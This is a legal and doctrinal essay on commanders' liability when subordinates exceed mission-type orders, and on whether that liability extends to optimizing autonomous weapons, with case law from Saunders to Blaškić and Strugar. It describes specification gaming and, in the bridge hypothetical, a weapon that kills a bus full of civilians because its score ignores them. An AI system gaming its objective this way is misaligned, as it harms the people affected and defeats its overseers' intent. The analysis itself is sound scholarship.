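# Commanders' liability when subordinates exceed mission-type orders, and whether it carries over to weapons that optimize objectives

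## Mission-type orders, optimizing weapons and the comparison between them

In a mission-type order, a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and why, and lets him choose the method. Most Western armies say they command this way and call it mission command. A subordinate who is free to choose his methods may choose criminal ones, and a court must then decide whether the commander is liable for the crimes. Courts have faced this question in war crimes trials since the Second World War.

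An optimizing weapon searches for the actions that score best on an objective set by people. As with a mission-type order, the commander states a result and leaves the means open, and the weapon may reach that result in a way nobody wanted. Whether this commander should be judged like the commander of a soldier who went too far depends on what a mission-type order contains, how optimization arrives at an action, and which rules of criminal law can make a commander liable.

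### What a mission-type order contains

Mission command rests on the view that war is too disorderly for detailed plans. As the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) explains, no commander knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to direct everything, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more of the situation. NATO similarly describes a philosophy of clear central intent and decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on command doctrine, objects that NATO's definition is too weak, since even the rigid Russian style of command leaves execution to subordinates. Under the stricter definition, the commander sets only the intent, and the subordinate makes the decisions as well as carrying them out.

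In American usage a mission order is not a special document. It is a way of writing the ordinary five-paragraph order (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) so that it fixes results and leaves method open. Four of its components bear on liability:

- The task: what the unit has to do, where and by when.
- The purpose: why it has to do so. The Army wants the emphasis here, because a subordinate whose task has lost its point can still serve the purpose.
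- The end state: the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends, for the enemy, his own force, the terrain and the civilian surroundings.
- The constraints: what the subordinate must or must not do, whatever method he picks. Some stand in the order itself. Others come from the rules of engagement and the law of war.

The commander's intent states the purpose and end state of an operation. The commander writes it personally, delivers it in person where possible, and keeps it to about a paragraph so that soldiers two levels down remember it. It also sets the bounds within which subordinates may use their initiative. Armies differ on how much it includes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which includes the method of the operation as well as the purpose and end state. Including the method gives the subordinate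 more information about means, which can matter when a court asks what the order covered.

Mission-type orders are short by design. The U.S. Army tells commanders to leave out standing procedures and whatever the force already understands. John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and strategist, thought the German system worked because of what superiors and subordinates did not have to tell each other. He likened it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom in how he does so.

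American doctrine requires a subordinate to use his initiative when his orders no longer fit the situation. If he cannot reach his commander or has no time to ask, he should act, as long as he stays within the commander's intent. A subordinate who departs from the letter of an order has therefore not necessarily exceeded it.

### The Prussian origin

The usual account begins with Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (the American manual misdates the battle to 1809). Reformers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for a better way to command large armies over long distances. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that a commander should issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to subordinates. Small Wars Journal traces the same history from Scharnhorst to the German Drill Regulations of 1888,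 which it calls the first formal adoption of mission command by any armed force.

*Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, disputes the first half of this story. Drawing on the historian Stephan Leistenschneider, it dates the method's beginning to 1858, when Prince William took over the regency, put Albrecht von Roon in charge of reorganizing the army, and ordered his generals to oppose premature interference by superiors. Scharnhorst's reforms gave later thinkers little more than a starting point. The later date looks better supported, since Leistenschneider set out to separate the concept from older regulations, and the word *Auftragstaktik* reached print only in the 1890s.

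Mission-type orders had opponents from the start. The so-called normal-tacticians wanted binding formations and feared that discipline would suffer. The 1888 manual rejected their position, but the dispute continued into the next century.

Their fear had some basis. The historian Marco Sigg, who studied German practice from the wars of unification to 1945, found little independent action at the lower levels in the Second World War. In 1944 one training chief put deviation from orders at 5 percent. At higher levels, Sigg found commanders who used their freedom to go well beyond their orders, and some officers passed off operations of their own choosing as obedience to an order "to destroy the enemy". Sigg sees a thin line between exceeding a remit and acting independently in its spirit. Human subordinates, too, can follow the words of an order and defeat its purpose, so a fair comparison with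 machines cannot start from an idealised soldier.

### How an optimizing weapon arrives at an action

An optimization problem, as the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Constraints* sets it out, has variables, each with a range of possible values. It has an objective function, which gives every complete assignment of values a number, and a criterion, typically to make that number as large or as small as possible. For a weapon the variables are the things it can do: where to move, what to strike, when, with which munition. One full set of values is a course of action. Constraints rule out some courses of action whatever their score, and the software searches the rest for the best one:

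choose *a* from *A* so that *S*(*a*) is as small as possible,

where *A* is the set of courses of action that the constraints permit and *S*(*a*) is the score of one of them. (Where a high score is good, the search looks for the largest value instead.) The search may run in the field, each time the weapon plans. It may also have run earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program tries actions many times over and a reward signal strengthens whatever scored well, so that the finished weapon carries responses which the search has already selected.

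Nobody writes out *A*. People specify the objective and the constraints, and *A* includes everything the machine can physically do within those constraints. Ten successive decisions with ten options each make ten billion courses of action, and the weapon may well select one that no person considered. Finding such solutions is a large part of what the weapon is for, so this is not a malfunction. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe the same property in AI agents that support commanders' decisions but do not fire weapons themselves. Operators give these agents an objective without a method, and designers cannot list in advance the actions that follow.

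The trouble comes from what the objective omits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only *k* of *n* variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the solution may be highly undesirable. A variable outside the objective has a weight of zero, so the optimizer will trade any amount of it for the smallest gain in the objective.

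Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about sixty examples. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled round hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. These are early toy cases, and researchers have since measured how often newer systems do the same.

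Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification, not to a flaw in the algorithm. They expected correct specification to matter more as algorithms improved, because a strong optimizer can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. The same ability also produces solutions that people admire, such as the move with which AlphaGo surprised expert Go players in its match against Lee Sedol. Welcome and unwelcome surprises lie on one spectrum, and Krakovna and colleagues had no objective way to tell them apart. A commander who hopes his subordinates' ingenuity will surprise him is in a similar position.

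Armed forces are already working toward machines that take orders in this form. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the Pentagon bodies behind the prize, wanted people to command in plain language, stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which are close to the headings of a mission-type order.

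Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine a soldier giving an autonomous swarm its objective and purpose, together with any limits and preferences. The soldier and the algorithm would need to share a set of contextual reference points, which Jensen and Kwon would have the Army collect as data. Hepworth and colleagues go further and propose basing the whole relationship between commander and machine on the commander's intent. But in their table matching the principles of mission command to machines, only competence and risk acceptance carry over fully. Understanding, intent, orders and initiative carry over in part, and mutual trust does not carry over.

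### Ordering and command responsibility

Ordering is a form of criminal liability for a person in authority who instructs another to act, knowing or accepting that a crime will result. The instruction need not name the crime. A commander who sends men to "clear" a village, aware that they will very probably kill its inhabitants, can be guilty of ordering those killings. Because he is liable for giving the order, his state of mind when he gave it is decisive. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime must also have occurred or been attempted.

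Command responsibility, which lawyers also call superior responsibility, attaches to an omission. It is the criminal liability of a superior who failed to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes, and he need not have ordered or wanted them. It has three elements:

1. A superior-subordinate relationship. The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish it.
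2. Knowledge. He knew of the crime, or had reason to know that his subordinates were about to commit it or had done so. Reason to know means that he possessed information alarming enough to require him to inquire. The Statute of the International Criminal Court asks more of military commanders and also covers what they should have known.
3. Failure to prevent or punish. He did not take the necessary and reasonable measures that were open to him.

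Both forms of liability require an underlying crime and another person who commits it or begins to, and lawyers dispute whether a weapon can take the subordinate's place. Both are narrower than the responsibility that armies assign to their officers. The U.S. Army holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and that they remain solely accountable for what their subordinates do. This is a rule of doctrine, and an officer can fall short of it without committing a crime.

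### The bridge

In a hypothetical case, a battalion needs the night to take up a position behind a river and will need the bridge in the morning. Its commander orders that no enemy vehicle cross before 0600 and that the bridge be left standing. In one version, a lieutenant carries out the order with his platoon. In the other, an optimizing weapon carries it out. The commander has approved the weapon's settings, which are to minimize the number of enemy vehicles that cross before 0600, subject to the constraint that the bridge stays standing.

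In both versions, a civilian bus carrying passengers approaches the bridge by road. The lieutenant has his men destroy it so that the wreck blocks the road. The weapon destroys the same bus at the same spot because a wreck there minimizes the expected number of crossings. No enemy vehicle gets across, and at 0600 the bridge is standing. The commander had not mentioned civilian vehicles to the lieutenant, and neither the weapon's objective nor its constraints referred to them.

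| Part of the order | What the lieutenant had | What the weapon had |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep enemy vehicles from crossing until 0600 | A score: the number of crossings before 0600 |
| Purpose | Give the battalion the night to take up its position | Nothing |
| End state | Enemy vehicles still on the far bank, bridge ready for the battalion's use | Nothing beyond the score and the constraint |
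| Constraints | Leave the bridge standing; also the law of war and the rules of engagement, which he knew from training | Leave the bridge standing |

A real weapon would have more constraints than this one, very probably including one on civilian vehicles. This simplified example isolates a problem that longer lists also have, because every list leaves something out.

In both cases the commander set a result and one limit, and the result came about within that limit by a means he had not chosen. An observer on the far bank would see no difference between the two nights. Richard and colleagues similarly point out that when an AI agent reorders a commander's priorities, an outside observer cannot tell whether it is responding to new intelligence or has misread his intent. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats misalignment as first of all a problem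 between humans, and the conduct of the German generals who did as they pleased under an order to destroy the enemy supports this view.

The difference at issue is judgment, meaning the capacity to recognise that an act would meet the words of an order but still be wrong, because the purpose does not call for it or the law forbids it, and to hold back for that reason. Mission command depends on this capacity. Under American doctrine, subordinates must use their judgment and are expected to have an ethical basis for their decisions, which is why a commander can write such a short order. The lieutenant had this capacity. He knew what a bus full of passengers was and decided to destroy it anyway, and a court can convict him for that.

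The weapon's search took no account of the passengers. Suppose that firing on the enemy vehicles as they approached would have let two of them across on average, and that wrecking the bus would have let one across. The search selects the bus because fewer vehicles cross. It would have done the same if the difference were a hundredth of a vehicle, or if twice as many people were on board. Now suppose the score includes a penalty of *w* crossings for each civilian killed, and the bus carries forty passengers. Destroying the bus then scores 1 + 40*w*, so the weapon fires on the enemy vehicles instead once *w* exceeds 1/40. The reference points that Jensen and Kwon would give to a machine might supply such a number, or something subtler with the same effect. The lieutenant did not need such a penalty in his orders to know that he must not kill the passengers.

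## Deciding whether an act went beyond the order

Whether the lieutenant at the bridge exceeded his order depends on what the order covered, and a mission-type order leaves much of that unstated. His commander did not mention civilian vehicles. Because the commander deliberately left the method open, his silence neither permitted an attack on the bus nor prohibited it. A court has to work out what the order covered from the rest of its terms and the rules that applied alongside it.

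### Reading the order

A court can work from what the commander said towards what he had no need to say:

1. The words. Establish what the commander told the subordinate to do, where and by when. What counts is how a soldier in that unit would have understood him at the time, so jargon, earlier orders and tone of voice all matter.
2. The purpose and end state. Ask whether the act served them, or at least whether the subordinate could reasonably have thought so.
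3. The express limits. Check the act against everything the commander ruled out.
4. The rules of engagement. These are directives from higher authority on when and how a unit may use force. They form part of every order the unit receives, even if the commander does not repeat them.
5. The implied limit to lawful means. Unless the evidence shows otherwise, a commander who leaves the means open leaves only lawful means open.

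An act can fit an order's purpose but not its wording, or the reverse. Suppose the lieutenant learns that enemy vehicles are fording the river a kilometre upstream, and he moves half his platoon there without asking. He has exceeded the letter of the order, which concerned only the bridge, but he has kept to its intent, and his act would be commendable under American doctrine. Now suppose the battalion radios at midnight that it has given up the position. If the lieutenant keeps firing at vehicles until 0600, he is following the letter of the order but no longer serving its intent.

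The distinction affects the commander's defense. If the lieutenant commits a crime at the ford, it helps the commander little that the order named only the bridge, because going to the ford was the kind of initiative he wanted. He has a better argument if the act served none of his aims, although a court may then ask why he worded the order broadly enough to cover it.

Rules of engagement cannot make a crime lawful, but they are often stricter than the law. For instance, they may forbid fire near a hospital when the law of war would allow it. A soldier who breaks such a rule has exceeded his order but has not necessarily committed a crime.

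A mission-type order covers only lawful means because the commander's own authority is limited. Germany's Soldiers Act lets a superior give orders only for official purposes and in keeping with international law, statute and service regulations. American military law punishes disobedience only when the order was lawful. A subordinate therefore has no reason to read a general order as permission to commit crimes.

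An order can only be presumed to exclude crimes. If orders always excluded them, every crime would exceed orders, and a commander could order a massacre without liability as long as he never named it. The presumption weakens if the commander knew that no lawful method could produce the result in time, had tolerated similar acts before, or told his men to ignore the rules. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia weighed such evidence in the cases of generals Pavle Strugar and Tihomir Blaškić.

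### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

In a recent American case, nobody has publicly established even the wording of the order. On 2 September 2025, U.S. forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration accused of carrying drugs. Two of the eleven people on board survived the first missile. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that the two men clung to the capsized hull for some 45 minutes while Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, consulted his senior legal adviser. Bradley then ordered a second strike, which killed them.

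Who ordered the second strike is no longer in serious dispute. The White House named Bradley, and he told lawmakers the same. The dispute concerns the order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Bradley was carrying out, of which there are several accounts:

- The Washington Post reported that Hegseth gave a spoken order, before the first missile, to kill the entire crew, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
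- Bradley told lawmakers that he had received no order to kill everyone on board. Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025) notes that leading members of both parties confirmed this.
- Representative Adam Smith summed up the order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat", in WPLG Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn’t issue ‘kill’ order before secondary attack* (2025).
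- Five officials said that Hegseth ordered a strike that would kill the people and destroy the boat and its cargo. According to The Nightly's *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors*, they added that he did not specify what should happen if the first missile failed to do all of this.

The order in the officials' version resembles a mission-type order because it set a result and gave no instructions for the case that arose. The second strike was within the wording of that order, since the two survivors were among the people Hegseth wanted dead. Defenders of the strike also appeal to the order's purpose. Defense One (2025) quoted a White House statement that described Bradley as making sure the boat was destroyed and the threat eliminated. CNN's sources said he acted out of fear that the men might float to safety and go back to trafficking.

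However, if Hegseth's order was implicitly limited to lawful means, the second strike exceeded it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual calls it "dishonorable and inhumane" to attack people left helpless by shipwreck. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking told Turse that the admiral did not regard the men's waving as a "two-arm surrender". But the law protects shipwrecked people whether or not they surrender, provided they do not fight on.

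Hegseth has not used that defence. He said Bradley had "complete authority" and made the correct decision. Approving an act afterwards is not ordering it, but a prosecutor could use the approval as evidence of what the order had meant. Critics also deny that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug traffickers. If they are right, the first strike was unlawful too, and Bradley had no lawful mission to exceed.

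Congressional committees promised to investigate, and the watchdog group American Oversight sued for records of the alleged order. In August 2026 a Pentagon report on civilian casualties counted no civilian deaths in the boat strikes. Government officials called the report "sickening" and a "joke", according to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026). Even an accurate count would not settle whether the second strike was legal, because shipwrecked fighters have the same protection as shipwrecked civilians. The public accounts of what Hegseth ordered still contradict one another.

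### Departure from instructions in the common law

Once a court knows what the order covered, it needs a rule for when a departure from the order frees the person who gave it from liability. English judges faced this problem in 1573, long before armies issued mission-type orders, when they tried John Saunders, who wanted to kill his wife to marry another woman. His friend Alexander Archer advised poison, bought it and gave it to him. *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* (Crofts, 2013) reprints the original report of what followed. Saunders gave his wife the poison in a roasted apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders objected that apples were bad for small children, but he watched the girl eat it because taking it away might have drawn suspicion. His wife recovered, but their daughter died.

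The judges held Saunders guilty of murdering his daughter. They did not hold Archer liable as an accessory, because he had agreed to the wife's death and the daughter's death was a separate matter. Edmund Plowden, who reported the case, compared it to arson. A man who orders the burning of one house is not an accessory if his agent knowingly burns a different one, but he is if the fire spreads from the first house to a second. Later lawyers gave the same explanation for why Archer was not liable. Saunders could have stopped his daughter and chose not to, so her death was his own decision and not an accident of the plan.

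The judge Michael Foster turned such cases into a general test in 1762. The person who instructed an agent was an accessory if the agent complied "in substance" and varied only the time, place or manner of execution, but not if the agent wilfully and knowingly committed a felony of another kind. Foster still held the instigator liable for a crime beyond his instructions if it was "a probable consequence of what was ordered or advised", as when a man advises a robbery and the robber kills the victim. Foster judged this by the ordinary course of events, whatever the instigator had foreseen.

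Nineteenth-century judges moved away from this. In 1831 two men went out at night to steal apples, and one of them beat a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to acquit the other man if the two had agreed only to steal and his companion had struck on impulse. The other man could be convicted only if he shared a purpose that included extreme violence against anyone who tried to catch them.

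The law shifted back in 1984, when the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, decided *Chan Wing-Siu*. Under its rule, a person who joined in one crime and foresaw that a companion might commit another was guilty of the second crime as well. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court called this a wrong turn. It held that the defendant must have intended to encourage or assist the crime, and that a jury may treat foresight as evidence of that intent but not as a substitute for it.

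Three parts of the judgment matter for orders that leave the means open. First, the defendant need not know which crime the other person will choose, as long as it falls within a range of crimes he meant to encourage. The judgment's example is a man who guided a carload of attackers to a country inn, knowing that they planned violence but not whether they would shoot or bomb. Second, intent can be conditional. Bank robbers may hope never to use their guns and still intend to fire if they meet resistance. Third, if the other person does something that nobody in the defendant's position could have contemplated, that act may relegate the defendant's own part "to history". He then bears no criminal responsibility for a resulting death, not even for manslaughter, which otherwise covers many killings that go further than the defendant intended.

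The decision remains disputed. *The Demise of "Parasitic Accessorial Liability"* (2016) reviews cases from 1553 onwards and argues that *Chan Wing-Siu* only stated openly what earlier judges had been doing. On that view, the court changed the law while claiming to correct it. Later in 2016, the High Court of Australia declined to follow the British decision and kept liability based on foresight.

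### German law and the Tadić judgment

German lawyers call such a departure an *Exzess* and measure it by the intent of the person they want to hold liable. An instigator is liable for what he intended the other to do, and anything beyond that is the perpetrator's own crime. The threshold for intent is fairly low, because under the standard of *dolus eventualis* the instigator need only have recognised the crime as possible and accepted it. If he saw the danger but seriously trusted that nothing would happen, he was at most negligent. For accomplices who act together, the Federal Court of Justice adds that a person who is indifferent to how the others carry out an agreed crime is liable however they do it.

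German courts are stricter than the judges of 1573 when the agent makes a mistake. In a case before Prussia's highest court in 1859, a merchant named Rosahl had hired a worker named Rose to kill a carpenter. Rose waited in the dusk and shot a schoolboy whom he took for the carpenter. The court still held that Rosahl had instigated the murder. The Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly in 1990 on a father who had hired a man to kill his son. The killer shot a neighbour by mistake, and the judges thought such a mix-up well within ordinary experience. Rose, unlike Saunders, was trying to do what he had been hired to do. Both systems therefore distinguish an agent who departs from the plan on purpose from one who makes a mistake, though by different rules.

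Under Germany's Military Penal Code of 1872, the superior who gave an order was solely responsible if carrying it out broke the criminal law. The subordinate also became liable, as a participant, if he had exceeded the order or had known that it aimed at a crime.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) extended liability further in *Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic* (1999). Duško Tadić belonged to a Bosnian Serb armed group that attacked villages. Five men were killed in one village, Jaskići. The prosecution did not prove that he had killed any of them, and the trial judges acquitted him of the killings. The appeal judges concluded that his group had committed the killings and asked whether he was liable for what its other members had done.

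The judges in *Tadić* began from the principle that nobody is criminally liable for acts in which he took no part. They then held that a person takes part if he contributes to a common criminal purpose, and that in some circumstances he is liable even for crimes outside the common plan. Liability for those further crimes is called extended joint criminal enterprise. It requires that the accused participated in the plan, that it was foreseeable that a member of the group might commit such a crime, and that the accused willingly took that risk. Tadić had joined in a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the Prijedor region by inhumane acts, and the judges found that he knew people might die.

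The judges described the accused's state of mind inconsistently. Different passages of the judgment refer to indifference to a predictable result, dolus eventualis and advertent recklessness, though the judges ruled out mere negligence. Other courts have been reluctant to accept the doctrine. In 2010, judges at the Cambodian tribunal found no basis for it in the customary law of the 1970s, and the Statute of the International Criminal Court contains no equivalent.

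### Where the tests disagree

The differences are clearest when the order is itself criminal. Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to steal fuel from a farm, and the lieutenant shoots and kills the farmer. The table shows the commander's liability for the killing as an intentional crime.

| Test | The killing was likely, but the commander never thought of it | He foresaw it as a possibility but did not want it | It was unlikely, but he had agreed to it if the farmer resisted |
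|---|---|---|---|
| Foster, 1762 | Liable | Liable only if it was also probable | Liable, since it was part of what he ordered |
| *Chan Wing-Siu*, 1984, and Australia today | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| UK Supreme Court, 2016 | Not liable | Not liable on foresight alone | Liable |
| German law | Not liable | Liable only if he accepted the possibility | Liable |
| ICTY, 1999 | Not liable | Liable if he willingly took the risk | Liable |

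The middle column matters most for mission-type orders. Any experienced commander foresees that a subordinate given wide discretion may commit a crime. If that foresight were enough, he would risk criminal liability each time he delegated.

The commander is protected from the harsher tests because his order is normally lawful. Foster's rule on probable consequences, the rule in *Chan Wing-Siu* and extended joint criminal enterprise all extend liability from one crime to another, and ordering men to hold a bridge is not a crime. In an Australian case of 1980, for example, a man regularly drove a friend out to pick up young women, and the friend murdered seven of them. The UK Supreme Court remarked that these outings were not illegal in themselves. They became criminal only once the men's common purpose included murder as a possible outcome.

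If the order was lawful, a prosecutor has to connect the commander directly to the subordinate's crime. This requires showing that the commander intended to encourage the crime, even if only conditionally, in England, and at least that the commander accepted it as possible in Germany.

### The lieutenant's excess

Destroying the bus was one way to keep enemy vehicles from crossing, so it fell within the words of the order. It also served the order's purpose, because it helped give the battalion the night it needed. At 0600 the enemy was on the far bank and the bridge was standing, as the commander wished, although a wreck remained on the road. The lieutenant also respected the order's one express limit.

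He therefore stayed within both the wording of the order and its stated intent. The bus was off limits because the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, a prohibition the rules of engagement will have repeated. The commander's defence depends on the order's implied limit to lawful means.

That limit applies on the facts so far. Nothing suggests that the commander wanted civilians attacked or had accepted that they might be, and the lieutenant had lawful targets and the weapons to engage them. Foster would have held the lieutenant alone responsible. The English and German tests lead to the same result.

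The conclusion would change with a few more facts. Suppose the lieutenant had reported that he had nothing that could stop an armoured vehicle, that the road had no other obstacle, and that only civilian buses used it at night, and the commander had replied, "Then use whatever comes along." An English jury could infer that the commander intended an attack on a bus if the occasion arose, and a German court could find that he had accepted one. The implied limit would no longer apply, and the attack would fall within the order.

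### What excess could mean for the weapon

The weapon in the other version minimised its assigned score and stayed within its constraint, but the commander may still want to say that it went too far. Exceeding orders could then mean departing from the stated objective, the commander's intent or the law.

If the order is taken to be the stated objective, the weapon did not exceed it. It found the lowest expected number of crossings and left the bridge intact. On this reading, the commander cannot use the defence in any case of specification gaming, because such behaviour satisfies the objective by definition. He can still use it for malfunctions, for instance if a faulty sensor made the weapon fire at something its settings excluded. Losing the defence does not make him guilty, because he may not have intended, or even thought of, an attack that the settings covered.

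If excess means a departure from the commander's intent, the defence becomes available again, but too easily, because any commander whose weapon produces a scandal can say afterwards that he never wanted this. The old law contains a sensible restriction. According to the report of *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, a man who has commanded a killing escapes liability if he countermands the order in time, but his "private repentance" does not help him. By the same reasoning, only an intent that the commander had expressed before the event should count. In the bridge example, even his expressed intent does not help him, because the weapon achieved the purpose and end state he had stated. He also wanted the passengers left alone, but he had put that in neither his order nor the settings.

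An act can be treated as going beyond the order because it broke the law, and this is the most tempting reading to carry over to weapons. It clears the lieutenant's commander because the law of war binds the lieutenant personally. He knew the prohibition, broke it and can go to prison for it. The weapon has no legal duties, and none of its settings represented the prohibition. If the killing of the passengers counted as the weapon's excess, the commander would be cleared and there would be no subordinate to convict. The unlawful result therefore cannot excuse the commander, and it is a reason to examine what he did.

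Foster cleared the instigator when the agent "wilfully and knowingly" did something else, and Archer escaped liability because Saunders let his daughter eat. In both, a second person's own decision broke the connection. The difficulties here arise because no such decision occurred inside the weapon. German lawyers do speak of the excess of a "tool", but they mean a person whom someone else is using, for example through deception, and who then does more than the user intended.

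Foster's test of probable consequences carries over more readily, because it depends on the course of events and not on an agent's will. Suppose that on 30 nights in 100 a civilian vehicle approaches the bridge before 0600, and that on 20 of those nights wrecking it scores better than any other action. The chance of such an attack on a given night is then 20 per cent, so the attack is not probable. But on a night when wrecking the vehicle scores best, the attack is certain. Australian judges made a similar point in 1980 about an accomplice who helps to plan a robbery and agrees that the robber will shoot in the unlikely event of meeting a guard. The accomplice's agreement to the shooting is what matters, however unlikely the meeting was.

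The accomplice, however, had agreed to the shooting, whereas the commander approved the weapon's settings without knowing that they amounted to "if a bus comes and a wreck would help, destroy it". He therefore did not intend the attack under the English test or accept it under the German test. That is why he escapes liability as an accessory, and he does not need to argue that the weapon exceeded its orders.

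## What the excess-of-orders defence has achieved in court

Commanders accused of war crimes have often answered that their troops exceeded their orders. This defence works best against a charge of ordering the crimes and is much weaker against command responsibility, because a commander can fail to supervise his men without ordering anything criminal. Judges heard versions of it in the ICTY trials of Tihomir Blaškić and Pavle Strugar and in the American courts-martial over the My Lai massacre, with very different outcomes for the commanders.

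### How likely the crime must be

Blaškić, a colonel, commanded the Bosnian Croat forces in Central Bosnia. On 16 April 1993, Bosnian Croat troops attacked Ahmići and neighbouring villages, killed Muslim civilians, burned houses and destroyed a mosque. In March 2000, trial judges convicted Blaškić on nineteen counts for this attack and other crimes in the region, and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. They found that he had ordered the crimes at Ahmići, and that even if he had not intended a massacre, he was guilty because he had knowingly accepted the risk that his order would lead to crimes.

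In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić* (2004), the appeal judges rejected this test. Troops may always commit crimes, so if any known risk were enough, every commander who issued an order would be criminally responsible.

To find a better threshold, the appeal judges compared national laws. The Model Penal Code, which influenced the criminal law of most American states, defines recklessness as conscious disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". In a 1985 murder case, the High Court of Australia held that someone who kills unintentionally is guilty of murder if he knew that his act would probably cause death or serious injury, but not if he knew only that it might. French, Italian and German law require a lower probability but also require that the person accepted the result.

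The appeal judges drew on both traditions. A person is guilty of ordering a crime if he orders an act "with the awareness of the substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed" in carrying out the order. Giving the order with that awareness counts as accepting the crime, so the prosecutor need not prove acceptance separately.

The judges set the threshold of substantial likelihood above the mere possibility that suffices in extended joint criminal enterprise, where the accused already intends to further a criminal purpose. They did not give a figure for it.

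Only what the commander knows when he gives the order counts, not what a more careful officer would have realised or what the commander learns an hour later.

### The order before Ahmići

The case against Blaškić relied heavily on a written order for troops to be ready to fire at 05:30 on 16 April. The trial judges saw no military objective in the area and read it as an order to attack. On appeal, the ICTY judges read it as a lawful order to prevent an attack. Military intelligence had warned that the Bosnian army might advance through Ahmići to cut off Busovača and Vitez. The order called for a blockade and did not name Ahmići. Blaškić had addressed it to a regular brigade and a special unit, while the new evidence pointed to the military police and a unit called the Jokers as the killers.

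Much of this evidence came from Croatian archives that opened only after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999. According to one report, a group that did not include Blaškić met at the house of Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, the night before the attack. The group reportedly agreed to have all the men in Ahmići killed and the village burned. The same report suggests that Blaškić had earlier warned unit commanders against committing crimes. If this account is right, the killers were carrying out someone else's order rather than exceeding Blaškić's.

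Blaškić might still have known what his troops were likely to do. The trial judges had relied on orders in which he had tried to restrain them. He had forbidden looting and the burning of Muslim houses, and on 17 March 1993 he had told commanders to identify soldiers inclined to crime, who were to hand in their weapons and uniforms by 29 March. The appeal judges thought these orders showed, at most, that he knew of a "mere possibility" of crimes. The orders also showed that he had taken steps against it. The ruling matters to officers who give mission-type orders, because an officer's written warnings to his troops also record what he feared they might do, and under the trial judges' test those warnings could have helped to convict him.

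The appeal judges reversed Blaškić's convictions for ordering the crimes at Ahmići and in several other places. They also reversed his conviction under command responsibility for Ahmići, after he had argued that the military police answered to Kordić and others and that he had no effective control over them.

Some of his convictions survived, including one for ordering the use of detainees to build military defences. Excess of orders is no defence to that charge, because the act he ordered was itself the crime. He also remained liable as a superior for crimes in detention facilities. The judges reduced his sentence from 45 years to nine. Judge Inés Mónica Weinberg de Roca dissented over Ahmići, objecting that the majority had not given the usual deference to the findings of the trial judges, who had heard 158 witnesses over more than two years.

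### Strugar's order to take Mount Srđ

General Pavle Strugar's order was closer to a mission-type order. In late 1991 he commanded an operational group of the Yugoslav People's Army around Dubrovnik, on the Croatian coast. Croatian forces held a fort on Mount Srđ, which overlooks the city and its walled Old Town, a World Heritage site where 7,000 to 8,000 people lived. On 5 December Strugar ordered his forces to take Srđ the next morning. The trial judges in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2005) found that he left the detailed planning and execution to the headquarters below his, under Admiral Miodrag Jokić. Captain Vladimir Kovačević, whose battalion held the ground around Srđ, led the assault.

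The planners settled on a small infantry attack with strong artillery support, which should have succeeded before noon. It went as follows:

- About 05:50: shells began to fall on Dubrovnik.
- About 07:00: General Veljko Kadijević, the federal defence secretary, told Strugar that European Community monitors had protested against the shelling.
- About 08:00: the infantry reached Srđ, and the shelling of the city intensified.
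- 11:15: a ceasefire that Strugar had ordered was due to begin, but the order did not reach every unit and the infantry kept attacking.
- After 14:00: the infantry began to withdraw without having taken the fort.
- After 16:30: the shelling ended.

The shelling of the Old Town killed two people, seriously wounded two more and destroyed or damaged 52 buildings and structures. The judges found that the gunners had deliberately fired on the town and that there were no Croatian military positions inside its walls.

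### Why the judges did not find that he ordered the shelling

No witness or document showed that Strugar had told anyone to fire on the Old Town, so the prosecution relied on circumstantial evidence. It argued that the Yugoslav army was "orders driven" and that a captain was most unlikely to launch a deliberate attack against his superior's intent. Kovačević had also visited Strugar's headquarters the evening before the attack, but such visits were not unusual for him, and the judges could not infer that he had received direct instructions there. The argument about the army's habits would be even weaker where officers practise mission command, because a captain's conduct then reveals less about what his general wanted.

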